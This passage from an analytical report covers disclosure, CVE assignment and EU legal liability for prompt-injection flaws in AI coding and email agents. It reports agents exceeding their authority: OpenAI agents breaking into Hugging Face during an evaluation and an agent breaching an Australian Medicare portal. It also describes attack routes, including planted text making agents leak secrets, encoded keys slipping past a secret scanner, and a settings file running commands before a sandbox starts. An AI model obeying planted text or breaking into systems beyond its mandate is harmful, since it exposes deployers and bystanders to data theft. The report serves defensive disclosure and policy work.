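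The number of exposed projects is unknown, but not every user of the three products is exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that run on changes proposed from outsiders' copies of a project. Some projects override this default, and workflows that respond to issues can be open to strangers in other ways.

### Whether the three flaws deserved numbers

Anthropic had an argument for not assigning a CVE number. It told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", which suggests that using it to review a stranger's code was a misuse. But Anthropic also rated the flaw critical and changed the software, and deployers had to act to protect themselves. Under the CVE Program's reasons for assigning a number, those facts support assigning one much more than they support Anthropic's silence.

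Whether GitHub's case merits an identifier depends on which defence one considers. Its secret scanner missed keys that the agent had encoded, but any scanner of this kind will miss some disguises, so that failure alone would be weak grounds for an identifier. GitHub also had software that removed secrets from the agent's commands, but those commands could still read the same secrets from other running programs. This looks like a specific mistake in how GitHub built the defence. GitHub reopened the report after Guan showed that the software was meant to prevent this sort of theft.

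Google's case is less clear because its main change was to the model's instructions. Still, the agent had publicly exposed a secret key through its normal tools, and Google considered the report worth a bounty. The CVE Program prefers to assign a number in doubtful cases, which suggests that this case should get one.

If the flaws in all three products warranted identifiers, each should have received its own, because the products do not appear to share the faulty code and each vendor could fix its product without the others. A single identifier for Comment and Control would have recorded a method of attack, leaving deployers to work out which of their products and versions it affected.

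The rules already covered AI products, and the 72-hour procedure was available once Guan had published. However, vendors lacked an agreed way to describe a flaw that they could reduce but not remove. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to attribute the vendors' silence in part to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents.

### CVE-2026-54316 and CVE-2026-12537

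Two later flaws in coding agents did receive identifiers, but neither identifier covers the flaws that Guan reported. A deployer who fixed both later flaws could therefore still be vulnerable to Comment and Control.

The CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) describes CVE-2026-54316, a flaw in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. The tool treated all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models, as approved in advance. An attacker who had already planted text could make the agent contact the attacker's own pages there and leak data through the pattern of requests, without triggering a permission prompt. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

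The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-12537* describes a flaw affecting Google's Gemini CLI and the GitHub Action that runs it. A malicious settings file could make the software that starts the agent's sandbox run an attacker's command on the host machine before the sandbox was in place.

| | CVE-2026-54316 | CVE-2026-12537 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned by | GitHub | Google Cloud |
| Advisory | 17 June 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
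| CVE record | 23 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Severity, CVSS version 4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| First repaired version | Claude Code 2.1.163 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and its Action 0.1.22 |

The dates and the Google score come from the CVE Program's Claude Code record, GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) and Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026).

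The later flaws probably got identifiers when Guan's did not because each of them had a definite location in the code. One was an approval list that covered too much, and the other was a program that handled its input unsafely. The vendor could correct the mistake and name the first safe version, as with any other software. The Claude Code record lists the approval list as the flaw and the planted text as a condition of the attack. Severity does not explain the difference, since Anthropic scored Guan's finding at 9.4, well above the 6.0 for the Hugging Face flaw.

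This is the most useful precedent for reporting agent flaws. The identifier covers the attack path that planted text opens, and the vendor does not have to claim that its model will never follow such text again.

Google's advisory also addressed the deployers who had been told nothing in April. The copy in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* says that Google's Action normally runs the latest Gemini CLI, but anyone who has specified a version should upgrade and check the workflow's settings. It credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with the finding. A deployer who relied on CVE numbers alone would still have learned of the flaw two months late.

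At the Black Hat security conference in August, Novee presented more flaws of this kind, which let an attacker exploit coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through a single untrusted GitHub issue (Underhill, 2026, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*).

### Bargury's case against private reporting

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, argues that private reporting works poorly for prompt injection because nobody can patch the whole class of flaws. People who find a flaw normally keep it secret so the vendor can fix it before attackers learn of it. If no fix is coming, secrecy keeps deployers from protecting themselves and does little to hinder attackers who already know that models follow planted instructions.

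Comment and Control supports much of this. Six months after the first report, Anthropic's product still had more tools than it needed, and pinned projects had received no advisory. Guan also expects the pattern to work on email agents, chat bots and other systems whose makers did not receive the private reports. A finder cannot privately warn a vendor they have never heard of, so publication may be the only way to reach it.

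The argument works for the general weakness. It is already public that an agent may follow instructions in an email, so an embargo would be pointless. The argument works less well for a particular route from planted text to somebody's data, because a vendor can often close that route. Anthropic, for example, narrowed an approval list, and Google repaired a launcher. Publishing a working attack before either fix would have exposed users whose only protection was to stop using part of the product.

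Private reporting also protected users of products that Guan had yet to test. If Guan had published the full attack when Anthropic paid in November, anyone could have tried it on Google's and GitHub's agents, perhaps before either company received a report.

A defender of Bargury's view could reply that closing routes one by one never ends, as Anthropic's single blocked command suggests. That is a good objection to narrow repairs, but it is less convincing against removing a whole permission or allowing only the few tools an agent needs, which can stop attacks nobody has thought of yet. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* also describes the purpose of disclosure as spreading knowledge of flaws and their mitigations. A deployer can use a mitigation even if the vendor never produces a complete fix.

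The finder should therefore ask what the vendor will do during an embargo. A short embargo is worthwhile if the vendor commits to closing a particular route by a certain date. If the vendor calls the route intended behaviour or a known limitation and plans no change, the finder should quickly publish a warning with the permission deployers need to remove. The warning can leave out the working attack text, which would help attackers more than deployers.

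### A timeline for the travel firm's flaw

Suppose all three vendors accept the researcher's report. The agent maker needs 21 days to add a check for passport data, the mail service needs 60 days to build a list of approved recipients, and the model vendor expects its next model in 150 days. The agent maker agrees to lead because it understands how its software connects the other two products and its repair will take the least time.

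| Day | What happens | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher warns the travel firm, which withdraws the agent's permission to send mail | Other firms with the same agent and mail service |
| 1 | The firm identifies its suppliers and starts warning the 400 people. The vendors receive their reports and agree on an embargo until day 60, with an exception for finished repairs | The same firms |
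| 21 | The agent maker releases its check with a public advisory, which also explains how to withdraw the permission | Firms that neither update nor withdraw it, and the mail service's clients who use other agents |
| 60 | The mail service releases its recipient list, and the researcher publishes an account without the planted text | Clients who leave the list switched off and have no other protection |
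| 150 | The model vendor releases a model that obeys planted text less often | Any deployer who has left the route open |

Waiting for the model vendor would extend the embargo by 90 days without closing the route.

The harder decision is whether the agent maker should wait for the mail service. Suppose 300 other firms use both products, and half of them install the new check on day 21. Releasing it then leaves 150 firms exposed for the next 39 days, rather than all 300. The early release is worse if the advisory more than doubles the rate of successful attacks on each firm that hasn't updated. That could happen if the advisory contains the planted text, but is less likely if the advisory describes only the missing check and which permission firms should withdraw. Some of the remaining 150 firms will also withdraw that permission after reading the advisory.

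If somebody publishes the attack on day 10, the agent maker should issue its advisory that day. The check won't be ready, but every firm can already do what the travel firm did on day 0. If the mail service asks for another month when day 55 arrives, the lead should agree only if the service gives a firm date and nobody has seen further attacks. If the service stops answering, the lead should bring in a coordinator well before day 60.

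The flaw would probably receive one CVE number, for the agent software. The agent maker might object that its software worked as designed, but a default that lets an agent send passport data to any address can reasonably be called insecure. The mail service's tool did what its clients asked, so the change it is making is a new feature. The model's general tendency to follow planted text would not get its own number. The travel firm's private setup would not get one either, because the CVE Program advises against assigning numbers to products that were never publicly available.

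The firm can warn the 400 people without waiting for any of the vendors' dates. It can tell them that an outsider obtained their passport details, and what to watch for, without explaining how the agent failed.

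## Legal duties to repair, notify and compensate

The travel firm's suppliers agreed among themselves when to repair their products and tell the public, and any of them could have refused. The law sets other dates, which suppliers cannot change by agreement. This section sorts the legal duties by who must repair a flaw, whom they must tell, and who pays for the harm.

Several EU laws set these duties. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers repair and reports of attacks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers leaks of personal data. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for defective products. The AI Act divides duties among the companies that build and use AI.

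| Law | Main duty | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers report flaws that attackers are using | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, repair | Manufacturers design products securely and repair flaws | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| GDPR | Companies secure personal data and report leaks | Applies now, with changes under negotiation |
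| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers compensate people whom defective products harm | Covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers control the risks | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

### Who must repair

The Cyber Resilience Act makes the *manufacturer* responsible for repair. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product with digital elements, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. The maker of the travel firm's agent fits this definition. From December 2027, manufacturers must put products on the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must also repair later flaws "without delay" and normally support a product for at least five years. These duties don't apply to products already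 on the market by then unless somebody substantially modifies them.

Once a repair is available, the manufacturer must also publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected product. The manufacturer may delay publication in justified cases, but only until users have had a chance to install the repair. Such a rule would have barred Anthropic from changing its product after Guan's report on Comment and Control without issuing an advisory to users.

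The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition has no exception for behaviour the maker intended, so "by design" would be a weaker answer to a regulator than it was to OX Security. But the Act requires only a level of security appropriate to the risks, so an agent maker probably doesn't have to eliminate prompt injection, which nobody can do. The maker would have more trouble defending a default that lets an agent read strangers' mail and send passport details to any address.

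A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component, including an open-source one, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it writes a fix for the component, it must share the code. It need not report the flaw if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance.

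These rules would settle part of the MCP dispute. A company that sells an agent built on MCP's libraries would have to protect its customers even if the maintainers considered the libraries' behaviour correct.

The travel firm is not a manufacturer under the Act because it uses its agent but doesn't sell it. A software company that assembled the same parts and sold the result to travel firms would be a manufacturer. The travel firm's duty to close the leak comes from the GDPR, which requires companies to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk.

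### Hosted services and open-source stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, so whether it covers software depends on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act covers an app that a user installs, but generally not a web application that the user opens only in a browser. The travel firm's agent software is probably covered if the firm installs it on servers it rents, but probably not if the firm uses it through a website.

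Under the Act, a remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer developed the service, or had someone develop it, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and calls Anthropic's own model, so the Act probably covers the model service as part of Claude Code. The maker of the travel firm's agent relies on another company's model, and the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. Whether the Act covers a model could therefore depend on who makes the agent that uses it.

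A data leak harms people just as much wherever the software ran. Hosted services have security duties under a separate EU directive, NIS 2, but it generally covers cloud companies only if they are medium-sized or larger. A small company that offers an agent through a browser may fall outside both laws.

The Act also has lighter rules for an *open-source software steward*, an organisation that supports free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. Certain foundations qualify, probably including the one that now holds MCP. From December 2027 a steward must have a documented security policy and cooperate with the authorities. It must also report flaws that attackers are using, to the extent that it takes part in development. Regulators cannot fine stewards for breaking any of these rules.

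The law will therefore not force MCP's maintainers to change how the libraries start local servers. This leniency is reasonable, since a steward gives its software away and might stop if it faced heavy penalties. But the steward has the weakest duty to fix the libraries, even though it could do so once for everybody, while each company that sells a product built on them must fix its own product. Those companies can share their fixes with the steward, and after December 2027 they will have a legal reason to want the libraries changed.

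### Who must report an attack

The reporting duty already applies, including to products sold before it began. It starts when a manufacturer becomes aware of an *actively exploited vulnerability*, which means there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw in somebody's system without permission. The manufacturer then has:

- 24 hours to send an early warning;
- 72 hours, counted from the same moment, to describe the flaw, the attack and any protective measures;
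- 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available to send a final report.

The reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a platform that opened on 11 September 2026. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that stewards do not have to report until December 2027. Outsiders such as researchers will not be able to submit voluntary reports through the platform until a later phase.

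A researcher's demonstration does not start these deadlines. EchoLeak would not have required a report as an actively exploited vulnerability, because nobody is known to have used it against a real organisation. The travel firm's leak would, because an outsider used the flaw to take real data. The deadlines can start when the manufacturer learns of an attack from a customer complaint or a news story, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

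A manufacturer has to report an exploited flaw in another company's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. This prevents hundreds of companies from filing reports about the same library, but the authorities may hear only from the suppliers of the first few victims.

A manufacturer must report a flaw even when it is under embargo, but the national team may delay passing the report to teams in other countries while vendors finish a coordinated repair. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer doesn't tell them in time, the national team may do so.

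Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the repair or reporting rules. They cannot fine small companies just for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Notice under data-protection law

The Cyber Resilience Act protects a product's users, who in the travel case are the firm and its staff. The people whose data the firm holds depend on the GDPR for protection. The GDPR assigns most duties to the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf.

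Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, requires a controller to notify the data-protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, and to explain any longer delay. The controller need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A processor that learns of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay.

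The processor's duty to report breaches matters most when the deployer has no logs of its own, as could happen with ShadowLeak, where the data leaked from the agent service's machines. But a model vendor that learns its product *could* leak a customer's files has no duty under Article 33 to tell the customer until it learns that a leak has happened.

Article 34, which also appears in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), requires the controller to tell people about a breach of their data when it is likely to put them at high risk. The controller owes this duty to anyone the data describes, including people who have never dealt with the controller. Leaked passport details probably meet the threshold because a thief can use them for identity fraud.

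The law firm Perkins Coie explains that if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller may publish a notice instead, as long as it informs people equally effectively. The travel firm should not rely on this for the 60 relatives. It can reach most of them through the customers who booked for them, and people who have never visited its website would probably miss a notice there.

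A firm that discovers a leak today has 72 hours to report it. The Commission has proposed extending this limit to 96 hours and requiring reports to the regulator only for higher-risk breaches, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come.

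Thomas Helbing's *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* cites European guidelines under which a GDPR notice and notices under other security laws do not replace each other. The travel firm must still file its own report even if the agent maker has already written to ENISA.

### How the AI Act divides duties

Under the AI Act, the model vendor in the travel case is the provider of a general-purpose model, the agent maker is the provider of an AI system, and the travel firm is the deployer. But *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that answers a travel firm's email normally meets neither condition.

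The recruiter's CV-scoring system in David C's example would be treated differently, because recruitment is on the list. From December 2027, its provider would have to make it resilient against outsiders who try to alter its results, including candidates who hide instructions in a CV. The provider would also need written agreements with suppliers of tools and components, except for most open-source tools, specifying the information and help it needs from them. The recruiter, as deployer, would have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

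The model vendor has the same duties whether or not the system is high-risk. It must provide documentation of what the model can and cannot do to companies that build on it. Vendors of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also manage those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds the code's demands on misuse and cybersecurity much more extensive than the Act's.

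This arrangement passes information down the chain, from model vendor to agent maker to deployer. That would help a travel firm that didn't know its model could follow planted text. But *Regulating AI Agents* argues that disclosure by providers does not solve the problem of divided responsibility. This is convincing for a combination flaw, because each supplier can accurately document its own part without describing the danger that arises when the deployer connects the parts. The AI Act also gives victims no right to compensation, so they have to seek it elsewhere.

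### Who pays for a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive seems well suited to exploited agents. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Any individual who suffers covered damage can claim, with or without a contract, and does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers products that reached the market before that date.

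Several of its rules help with the difficulties that agents create:

| Difficulty | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|
| An outsider carried out the attack | A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability |
| The harm came from a combination of parts | Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with this one |
| Several suppliers contributed | If two or more are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them |
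| The victim cannot examine the software | Courts can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if proof is excessively difficult and a defect is likely |
| The product broke security rules | Courts presume a defect if those rules were meant to prevent this kind of damage |

The maker of a component is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains it, so a model vendor could still argue in its defence that the agent maker should have checked outgoing messages. The agent maker could not easily argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, because prompt injection is well known.

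The directive's main limit is that it covers only death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for work. A family could claim if planted text made their home agent delete their photographs, but normally not if it made the agent send the photographs to a stranger, because copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it. For the same reason, the directive would not cover the travel firm's leak or fraud losses that follow from the leak alone.

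The directive leaves such leaks to data-protection law, which is reasonable if that law applies to the party at fault. With agents, it may not apply, because the GDPR's duties fall on the companies that handle the data, and the maker of a flawed program may never have handled any.

### Air Canada and contract terms

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling by a British Columbia tribunal, is often cited as proof that companies are responsible for their AI systems. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal said this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why the passenger should have checked one page of the site against another.

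The ruling supports holding a deployer to what its system tells customers. It is weaker authority for cases where someone exploits an agent, because the passenger was a customer who relied on the airline's own information, no outsider had interfered, and nobody asked the tribunal to divide the loss between the airline and its suppliers. It was also a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts.

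A deployer that pays its customers may struggle to recover the money from its suppliers. Burgess points out that terms of service usually make the customer responsible for safe use and leave the provider responsible only for serious bugs. Suppose the travel firm owes 400 people €200 each, €80,000 in total, and its contract with the model vendor limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of €6,000. Even if the vendor accepted full blame, the firm would have to find the other €74,000 from its own funds, its insurer or its other suppliers.

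The Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from using such a term against an injured individual. The directive gives only natural persons a right to compensation, so it doesn't protect the travel firm, whose best chance to change the limit is before it signs the contract.

### Bystanders and two breaches without an outsider

Bystanders have not agreed to anyone's terms, but their claims depend on rules that protect strangers. Two events in 2026 raised questions about such rules, though no outsider hijacked the agent in either case.

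The first is the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The independent evaluator METR investigated the break-in in August. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

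The case is simpler than most exploits because OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the agents, and there was no outside attacker. A win for California could strengthen the argument that developers must guard against foreseeable harm to strangers. It would not settle how to divide a loss among a model vendor, an agent maker and a travel firm after a criminal has planted instructions. The state's claims are so far only allegations.

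Information Age reported in November 2026 that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that nobody told the government until September.

EU law did not govern the Medicare breach, but a similar breach in Europe would reveal a gap in the GDPR's notification rules. A controller has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, so the deadline would not start for a government that did not know about the breach. A processor must warn the controller, but a company whose agent broke in from outside would not be the government's processor, so that duty would not apply to it. The same problem could arise if an attacker exploited one firm's agent to enter another firm's systems, and the first firm might hold the only logs of the break-in.

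A proposed US law would address compensation for third parties more directly. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that Transformer described in December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Such a rule would cover events like the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also cover the travel firm's leak, depending on how Congress defined an unintended action, since the attacker intended the leak but the developer did not. If it did, the relatives could pursue a large developer instead of a small travel firm. But the developer would have to pay even if the deployer had ignored its warnings and given the agent far too much access, unless the law let the developer recover part of the money. Burgess would instead make whoever runs the agent responsible for harm to third parties.

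### The travel firm under EU law

Suppose the travel firm and all 400 people are in the EU. The firm receives the researcher's warning on day 0 and confirms the leak from its logs the same day. It tells its suppliers about the attack on day 1.

| Who must act | Whom they must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Travel firm, as controller | The data-protection regulator | Day 3 |
| Travel firm | The 340 customers and 60 relatives | Without undue delay |
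| Any supplier that processes data for the firm and learns of the breach first | The travel firm | Without undue delay |
| Agent maker, as manufacturer | The national response team and ENISA | Early warning by day 2, fuller notice by day 4, final report 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |
| Agent maker | The travel firm and, where appropriate, its other customers | After it learns of the attack, with no fixed number of hours |

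The agent maker has a duty to its other customers, so it should warn those 300 firms privately in the first few days. An attacker has already used the flaw, and the firms could protect themselves at once by withdrawing a permission. The warning should omit the planted text, and the full advisory should wait until the check is ready, which was day 21 in the coordinated timeline. Waiting until then to warn customers would be reasonable if only a researcher had found the flaw.

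The other 300 firms do not have to notify their regulators just because they ran the same software. But they should search their logs, because any firm that finds a leak of its own then has 72 hours to report it.

The 60 relatives have their strongest claim against the travel firm. Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone, with or without a contract, claim compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The relatives would have to show that the firm broke the rules, for instance by failing to secure their data, and that this harmed them. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of data misuse can count as harm. It also held that an outsider's attack does not by itself excuse the controller, which has to prove that its security was appropriate. The travel firm would struggle to prove this because of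 the permissions it had left its agent.

Claims against the suppliers look weaker:

- **The model vendor and the mail service** are liable as processors only if they broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went against the firm's lawful instructions. The mail service sent a message that the firm's own credential authorised.
- **The agent maker** may not be a processor at all if its software ran on the firm's servers and it never handled the data. The Product Liability Directive would help only a relative who suffered a covered harm, such as a diagnosed psychological injury.
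- **The outsider** is liable in principle, if anyone can find them.

The relatives could also sue a supplier for negligence under national law, but the rules differ between countries and a case could easily cost more than a new passport. They would probably claim from the travel firm, which would then have to recover what it could under its contracts. The agent maker, whose repair would protect the most firms, could be fined for failing to report the attack without owing the relatives any compensation.
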